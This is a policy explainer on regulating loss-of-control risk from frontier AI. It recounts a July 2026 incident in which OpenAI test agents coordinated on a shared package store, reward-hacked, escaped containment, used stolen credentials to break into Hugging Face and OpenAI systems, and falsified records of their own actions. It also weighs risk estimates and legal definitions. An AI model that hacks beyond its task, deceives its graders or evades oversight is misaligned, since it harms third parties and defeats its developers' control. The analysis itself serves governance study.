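# Regulating out-of-control AI: what governments and inspectors would have to do

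## What an out-of-control AI is, and what happened in 2026

An out-of-control AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts outside the effective control of its developer, its users and the authorities. Specialists call this situation "loss of control", and the popular name for such a system is "rogue AI". Cases range from mild ones, in which a system does something nobody wanted and its operator switches it off within hours, to the worst, in which nobody can switch it off or undo what it did.

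Most of the worry concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their models can now run as agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using tools such as code, files and the internet, sometimes for days. Much of this happens before the public hears of a model, because developers first use models inside the company for research, programming and testing. This is called internal deployment, and some models are never released beyond it.

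Developers train a model's behaviour, largely by rewarding results, rather than writing it line by line, and the training can reward the wrong thing. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the testing interface that let it reach the original, copied the original and received a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a simple form of misalignment, the mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developer intended.

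### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is different from misuse. A criminal who gets a model to write malware is misusing it, but the model is still under the criminal's control. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately assemble groups of hacking agents before long. That would also be misuse, even if the victim could not tell the result from an attack that no human had ordered.

The line between loss of control and ordinary malfunction is less clear. A model that misreads an invoice has malfunctioned, but its operator still has control because they can correct the entry or stop using the model. A malfunction can also cause people to lose control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list both misalignment and "pure malfunctions", which are failures unrelated to the model's goals, as possible triggers. Whether a case counts as loss of control therefore depends on whether people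 can still direct and stop the system, whatever the cause.

Experts disagree about how bad things must get before the term applies. Some definitions cover any failure to direct a model reliably, and others only situations with no clear way back. Stix and her co-authors work at Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, and they tried to sort the matter out by collecting scenarios instead of definitions. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and judged 12 concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. From these they derived the three degrees set out in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025):

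- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. A case that Stix and colleagues mention would fit here: a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. One of the scenarios from the literature has AI-caused electricity blackouts starting in the United States.
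- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The example is human extinction, the outcome in four of the twelve scenarios.

The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a US government risk assessment of 2011, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted the sum for inflation. They priced human extinction at $550 trillion and placed everything else on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

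score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale the $1.4 billion boundary scores 62.

The scale looks more exact than it is. Stix and colleagues wanted to measure severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. But they used the same dollar estimate for both, so their two-dimensional graph plots one number twice. A blackout that costs $30 billion and ends within a day would get the same persistence score as one that costs $30 billion because nobody can end it. This matters to regulators because persistence is most of what separates this risk from other industrial accidents. Stix and colleagues do say that their boundaries are approximate, and the three names are useful without the arithmetic.

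### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published its own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a second account, written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, as well as the messages the agents sent one another.

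The agents' assignment was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each exercise gives the agent a piece of software with a specified weakness, and the agent must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. It had also cut the agents off from the internet and intended them to work separately, but they shared one service, an internal store of installable software packages.

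Many of the exercises were broken. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. An agent stuck on one of these had a large budget of computing time and no honest way to finish. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed among themselves.

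On 8 July one such agent found that it could leave text in the package store where other agents would see it, and it posted a request for help. Within hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents running had taken part, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would give the rest information about the test. About 95% of the agents in the eventual attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained for persistence and teamwork. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on sale to the public.

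The break-in took about three days. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents combined credentials like these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and began to run their own commands on its servers. By that afternoon roughly 700 agents were taking part. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, took more credentials, reached a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

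No one at OpenAI stopped the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, though it did not know whose, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then its staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

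Agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own network, and the discovery began with a security alert about unusual account activity there on 19 July. That same day, agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

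OpenAI could have known sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

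The agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical postmortem, likewise said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without solving anything. But they had also read the published ExploitGym paper, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer, the program that grades the exercise, to search their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their computed flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and they went into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

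OpenAI names the attempt to look up solutions online as a primary driver, while the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, emphasize the agents' interest in the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records were for about 30%. These figures deserve some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. The two motives also overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt might reveal both an answer and how the scorer treated it.

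Many agents noted that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few withdrew, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). No agent alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Deception was common but narrow. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, in small trials aimed at the scorer. Signs that agents were hiding from people were rare and weak, though the investigators say their search could have missed stronger ones.

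Like OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed breaches. None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The one at Hugging Face would probably count as a Deviation in Apollo Research's scheme, because nothing in either account suggests losses near $1.4 billion and the two companies ended it by revoking credentials and stopping the runs.

### From a local failure to a catastrophe

A failure of this kind could endanger civilisation only if five conditions held: the system had dangerous capabilities, it pursued a goal that nobody intended, its containment failed, it spread or made itself hard to remove, and people had no means of recovery. There is less evidence for the later conditions than for the earlier ones.

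The July incident left no doubt that AI agents can hack. The agents discovered unknown flaws and chained them together against a company's live systems. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, even if it had run for a very long time. The incident provides no evidence about the other abilities that some catastrophe scenarios require, such as engineering a pandemic.

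The agents also pursued an unintended but trivial goal, which was to get a passing grade. Regulators should worry about how far the agents strayed from the exercise in pursuing it. In the same sample of 100 agents, 66 had expressed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. A trivial goal can lead to a serious intrusion because access is useful for almost any goal. No one has reported a goal that was hostile to people in itself, or one that reached much beyond the test.

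Containment failed more than once. Agents in training had reached the internet by 26 May. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the package store, which wiped the message board agents were using, and restarted its tests on 7 July. Agents had a new board running within about a day.

The agents spread only to a limited extent, and more serious cases remain conjecture. They used outside services as staging posts, including a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, so a foothold had outlasted the runs that created it. But OpenAI was running the agents as tests and could stop them by stopping the tests. A model would be harder to stop if it copied itself onto machines beyond its developer's reach, or if it were so deeply embedded in a power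 grid or an army that switching it off would do serious damage, but neither happened here.

A failure with no means of recovery is entirely hypothetical. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some of the agents whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues quote simply noted this, and one wrote that it would wait. OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July.

Apollo Research nevertheless argues that a serious loss of control is likely in the long run. Commercial and strategic pressure will push developers and their customers to give capable systems more access in areas where errors could do serious harm, such as critical infrastructure, defence and AI research. Systems may also extend their own access, as the agents did in July. Eventually, at least one system will have enough access and ability for a single trigger to cause a Bounded or Strict event. Apollo Research calls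 this a "state of vulnerability". From then on, safety depends on no such trigger ever taking effect, and nobody has yet shown that any complex technology is free of unknown failures.

The argument is a decent reason to expect accidents but a much weaker reason to expect extinction, because it gives no date or probability and does not show that a large failure must be permanent. Apollo Research calls this part of its work speculative and recommends layers of safeguards that could delay the trigger indefinitely, which would be pointless if the outcome were inevitable.

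People disagree about how far the July incident should move anyone along this path. OpenAI calls it an outlier that needed a rare coincidence of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In a test built after the event, adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own measurements, made with hindsight, but they suggest that ordinary precautions would have prevented this particular attack.

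OpenAI found that a training run behind the research model had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that they did so more often as training went on. That is a fault in how the model was made, which a better test environment would not fix. OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last one we get. It is unknown whether the same agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI, METR and Redwood had agreed to leave that question out of the investigation.

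## Deciding whether governments must control the risk

OpenAI and Hugging Face ended the July break-in themselves. Anyone who wants governments to control this risk has to explain why companies could not go on handling it that way. The usual explanation has four premises:

1. The harm would fall on people who never consented to the risk.
2. Competition punishes a company that slows down alone.
3. No company can bind its rivals.
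4. Only a state can compel access to a developer and stop it.

According to this argument, if all four premises are true, national leaders must take charge because nobody else can. The premises don't cover whether governments would manage the risk well or how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is extremely unlikely could therefore accept all four and still want no regulation.

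### Who bears the harm

AI models have already caused small harms to people who never consented. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither did the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into from evaluation environments or the company that a Meta model hacked. Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited all of these incidents when he proposed to ban the most capable systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

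That alone does not justify control in advance. Many activities put strangers at risk, and the law often acts only after an injured person sues. But lawsuits protect people only if the company can pay. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. A company of that size might barely survive a judgment for that much damage. No company could pay for a Strict loss of control, which is permanent, and there might be no court left to order payment. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of a 2023 white paper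 that argues for government intervention, leave open whether liability could replace regulation in some contexts. Liability probably could replace regulation for incidents on the scale of July's.

The point about consent also applies to lost benefits. People who are ill now never agreed to wait longer for a cure. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people would die because of a long delay, and people who favour slowing down should admit it.

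However, slowing the development of new models would not take away the existing ones. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on running existing models. A pause would still delay any cure that only a later model could find. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it improves safety. Amodei claims that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", but this is his judgement and has not been measured.

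### Whether companies could restrain themselves

The claim that developers lose business by showing restraint describes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two developers would both rather slow down together than race. Each can gain customers by racing if the other slows, and can avoid losing them by racing if the other races. So each races, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with the outcome they like less. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by late July 2026 the industry's leaders were coming to agree that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no company could risk starting one alone.

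Later events support a weaker claim. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July incident. Anthropic went public in November. Later that month, on the 30th, Amodei announced in a post reproduced by Common Dreams that the company was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. Companies can evidently slow down alone for weeks without ruin. Amodei wants a slowdown closer to a year or two, and no frontier developer is known to have given its rivals that much of a lead.

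The claim also suits the people who make it, because it gives a company that would stop "if only the others did" an excuse to continue. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, pointed out that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, and Common Dreams reports that this bill would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. A developer that felt trapped by competition should want the government to have that power.

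In the United States, the main obstacle to rival AI companies binding one another by contract is antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which raises problems under the Sherman Act, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits. Companies' inability to bind their rivals is therefore partly a product of the law, and a government could reduce it without inspecting companies or giving them orders.

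State legislators asked for roughly this in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They called on developers to negotiate a common framework for the pace of development, which third parties could verify. They expected AI to move faster than governments could but did not want the framework to replace government action. However, a voluntary framework covers only the companies that join, and the company that stayed out would have the most to gain. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei conceding that regulation is the most effective method because it reaches companies that would refuse to cooperate.

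The American Conservative argues that the rules would create a cartel, because only rich, established companies could bear the burden and new ones would fail early. The investor Marc Andreessen says Biden administration officials told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats this claim, which comes from his own account of private meetings.

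This fear is reasonable, but it applies to some rules more than others. Anderljung and colleagues would regulate only models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train, which would exempt ordinary start-ups. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten such developers in the United States, and companies of that size can afford an inspection. A limit on the pace of progress is more worrying because it could keep today's leading developers ahead, so a government that imposed one should give challengers some way to catch up. Incumbents may also help to write the rules. Anderljung's co-authors on the white paper included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the paper calls suspicion about such involvement "healthy".

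### What a state can do that others cannot

Developers have begun to give outsiders access voluntarily. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work in the company with access like an employee's. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. But a company can also withdraw access that no law requires it to give. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers warned that nobody could rely on the companies to volunteer information about risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*.

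The US government has shown that it can hold back a model. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Fortune (2026) reported both cases and noted that few rules governed them. But both concerned customers' access, and a power over releases would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already require developers to slow their work, though a reader commenting on its post objected that no law allows this. The use of export controls against Anthropic does not settle whether the government has that power.

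A government with these powers might still use them badly. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay by Amodei (2026), gives two old reasons to expect this. Regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, a point Amodei credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. People also often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, which is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Because of these worries, Anthropic at first asked only for transparency laws. Amodei now thinks the risks are definite enough to justify binding tests.

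The American government has little capacity to oversee AI. Kornbluh reports that its AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs. This is a reason to fund a regulator properly before depending on it. It would be a reason to have no regulator only if companies judged their own models well, and OpenAI's response to the June alert suggests that they do not always do so.

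All this makes a fairly strong case for legal powers over access, internal deployment and unwilling companies. The case for using them to slow everyone down depends much more on the size of the risk.

### What the parties want

Amodei wants governments and companies to set the pace of AI development together, and his September essay gives two reasons. First, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Second, he thinks that a more capable swarm, with the same degree of misalignment as the one in the July incident, could have done catastrophic damage.

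His plan begins with embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. Developers in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. None of these steps requires halting training. In his June essay he had already proposed a regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. In November he outlined legislation.

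The employees who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July asked for less. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but left open when anyone should use those tools. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count in which the signatories made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of Google's AI staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

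The request was modest enough that people who disagree about the danger could sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superhuman AI, called the result "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts disagreed about the safety of a bridge as they do about AI, somebody would close it immediately. Support for slowing development extends beyond the signatories. More than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

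President Donald Trump refused a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. His administration prefers self-regulation, and on 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes from the text:

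- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

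The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, though the companies promised to meet and agree on standards. Six companies made the same promise at once, so none bears the cost of audits alone, which eases the competitive problem a little. But a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the Accord. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

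A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, summarized in their one-page *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence" and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. Companies that broke the ban would face forced dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop such systems everywhere. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

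The sponsors have described the forbidden system in two ways. The summary describes a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. The summary's wording is much broader, and it might make models already on sale illegal, since a prosecutor could argue that they match people across a broad range of tasks.

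The British government acknowledges the risk but had no AI-specific law when the House of Lords Library briefed members for a debate in January 2026. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had said of AI in October 2025 that it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but ministers had not published a bill. They also intended to establish in law the existing AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and studies how to control them.

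Some opponents of regulation think the danger is exaggerated. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build*, from The Blaze (2026), recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was research director, for fear that it would be used for fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and no disaster followed. That is a fair reason to ask forecasters for evidence, but it has less bearing on the July break-in, which has already happened. Amodei also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to learn much from.

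### Estimates of the risk

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed and gave an estimate of the risk, which Tom's Hardware quotes in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, gave the BBC a similar figure that week, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave no number in the statement that Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

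| Who | Date | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | next decade | above 10% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Coxon, on AI developers' beliefs | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | by the end of the decade | "could" happen |
| Christiano | September 2026 | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "very near term" | "meaningful risk" |
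| Soares, on experts' views | July 2026 | AI destroys civilisation | none given | 2–20%, or above 90% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | everyone dies | none given | certain, if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods |

Sceptics mostly dispute whether such numbers mean anything. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that they are not based on data. Hinton partly agrees, and said in the same interview, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." The closest thing to a systematic estimate comes from a spring 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and experienced forecasters about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people. Bloomberg cited the survey in an article, carried in Greek by insider.gr, which said that AI would "probably not" kill us all but that the odds were still worryingly high.

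Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they describe different events. People could survive an irreversible loss of control, and the death of a tenth of humanity is far from extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, which gives an overall probability only when combined with the chance that a developer builds such a system. The estimates are also not independent. Hinton spoke in the week when Hubinger's figure was in the news, and he may have been judging that figure more than producing his own.

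The time spans differ too, and journalists change them. Hubinger said "within the next decade". Shendruk changed this to "by 2030", and the summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade", though the article itself quotes him correctly. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1.0% a year, and 10% over the four years to 2030 would be about 2.6%. The misquotation therefore makes the yearly risk seem about two and a half times as high.

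### What a government would have to believe

A policy is worth having if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

where p₀ is the probability of the catastrophe without the policy, p₁ the probability with it, H the harm and C the cost, including lost benefits. At Stix and colleagues' price for human extinction, $550 trillion, cutting the probability by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $550 billion, far more than any inspectorate would cost. This is too easy, because it would justify almost any policy whose supporters claimed a tiny effect. The published estimates are no help with the difference between p₀ and p₁. Most are guesses at p₀, and it is rarely clear what government action the person expected when making them. A government therefore has to form its own view of what each option would change.

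To leave developers alone, a government would have to believe either that catastrophe is too remote to matter or that companies will notice and correct problems before they grow. It would also have to expect smaller failures to come before any larger one and leave time to legislate. The July incident somewhat supports this view because the damage was minor and the companies repaired it, but the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June are evidence against it. The White House Accord relies on much the same beliefs, along with some confidence in auditors, whom the law does not require.

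Inspection requires less confidence about the size of the risk. The Carnegie Endowment argues that perhaps the chief task of regulation, for now, is to help society understand these dangers. A government that inspects must believe that assessors can tell a dangerous developer from a safe one in time. It must also be willing to act on a bad result, because inspection wastes money if no finding would change what the government does. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can yet reliably judge a model's future dangers, and fear that companies would simply carry on with a stamp of approval.

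Slowing AI development makes sense only if researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer. Amodei says that trying to make AI safe by studying the weak models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that current models are worth studying. If the important failures appear only in models that nobody has built yet, his reasoning suggests that a pause now would teach researchers little. The government must also believe that its rules can cover enough developers, including foreign ones, that those who slow down don't simply fall behind the rest.

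A government could ban superintelligence even if it thought the chance of it killing everyone was fairly small, just as Soares would close the bridge. It would have to believe that neither more time nor better inspection is likely to make such a system safe enough in the foreseeable future, and that the danger avoided outweighs the benefits lost. It would also need to be able to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished building it, and to stop people elsewhere from building one instead. Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks safe AI is possible and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get there first.

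## Writing the legal test for developers and risks

A government that wants to inspect developers, slow them down or ban what they are building must first describe its target in words that a court can apply. Drafters must decide which developers the law covers, which events count as the risk, and how much risk is too much. Their wording can determine whether the state has any role in an incident like the one in July.

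### Which developers the law covers

The first test in American laws on frontier AI is how much computation was used to train a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the state's law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. New York, Illinois and the main federal bill use the same figure.

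Computing power is a convenient test because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to aim for simple ones that companies can apply early and outsiders can verify. A test of what a model can do would be harder to apply early because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities, and understanding them often takes intensive testing. A company might build a dangerous model before learning that the law covered it.

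But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If researchers learned to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, a model as capable as one just over the legal threshold would need only about 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover it. The preamble to SB 53 acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that legislators may then have to act again.

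The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would tell a new Commerce Department official to consider efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold. Those gains are a reason to lower it, but the official could only raise it. The Canary Institute, in *Congress moves at tech pace*, asks Congress to reverse that restriction. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, European thresholds are lower, and regulators there can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. That power is probably the best remedy, because a regulator can use it when a small model turns out to be dangerous.

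The usual second test is revenue, which exempts small companies from the heavier duties. In California these duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent $100 million on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with wording from California's weaker law, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same revenue test as California's law.

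A revenue test misses a developer funded by investors rather than sales. The Canary Institute calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion by the institute's latest information. The company's website had about 320 words. If such a company trained a model above California's threshold, it would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not have to produce a safety framework or report on risks inside the company. It would have to publish a basic transparency report only once it "deployed" the model, which means giving a third party access for some purpose other than developing or evaluating it.

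The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test, but this only partly closes the gap. A "large" developer, which must publish a framework, has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. A "very large" developer, which must also accept continuous outside assessment, has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. The Canary Institute estimates that about five companies would qualify as very large. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a company that spent $20 billion on AI but had no revenue would have only the lightest duties.

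Large developers do have some duties for models they use only inside the company. Under SB 53, their frameworks must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that it will circumvent oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These duties matter because an unreleased model was behind most of the July attack. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes a more serious danger, in which a misaligned system that a company uses for AI research could pass its misalignment on to its successors before any release.

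A better test would cover any developer that uses a lot of computing power or spends a lot on AI, whatever its revenue. Measured capability could then determine how much each developer has to do.

### Which risk counts

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things in that incident:

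- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York copied this definition, and Illinois's version is "virtually identical", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The other measures differ more. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Stix and colleagues quote the definition in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote.

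| Measure | Operative words on loss of control | Harm required | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | the same | the same, but a fall in share value does not count as damage | amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
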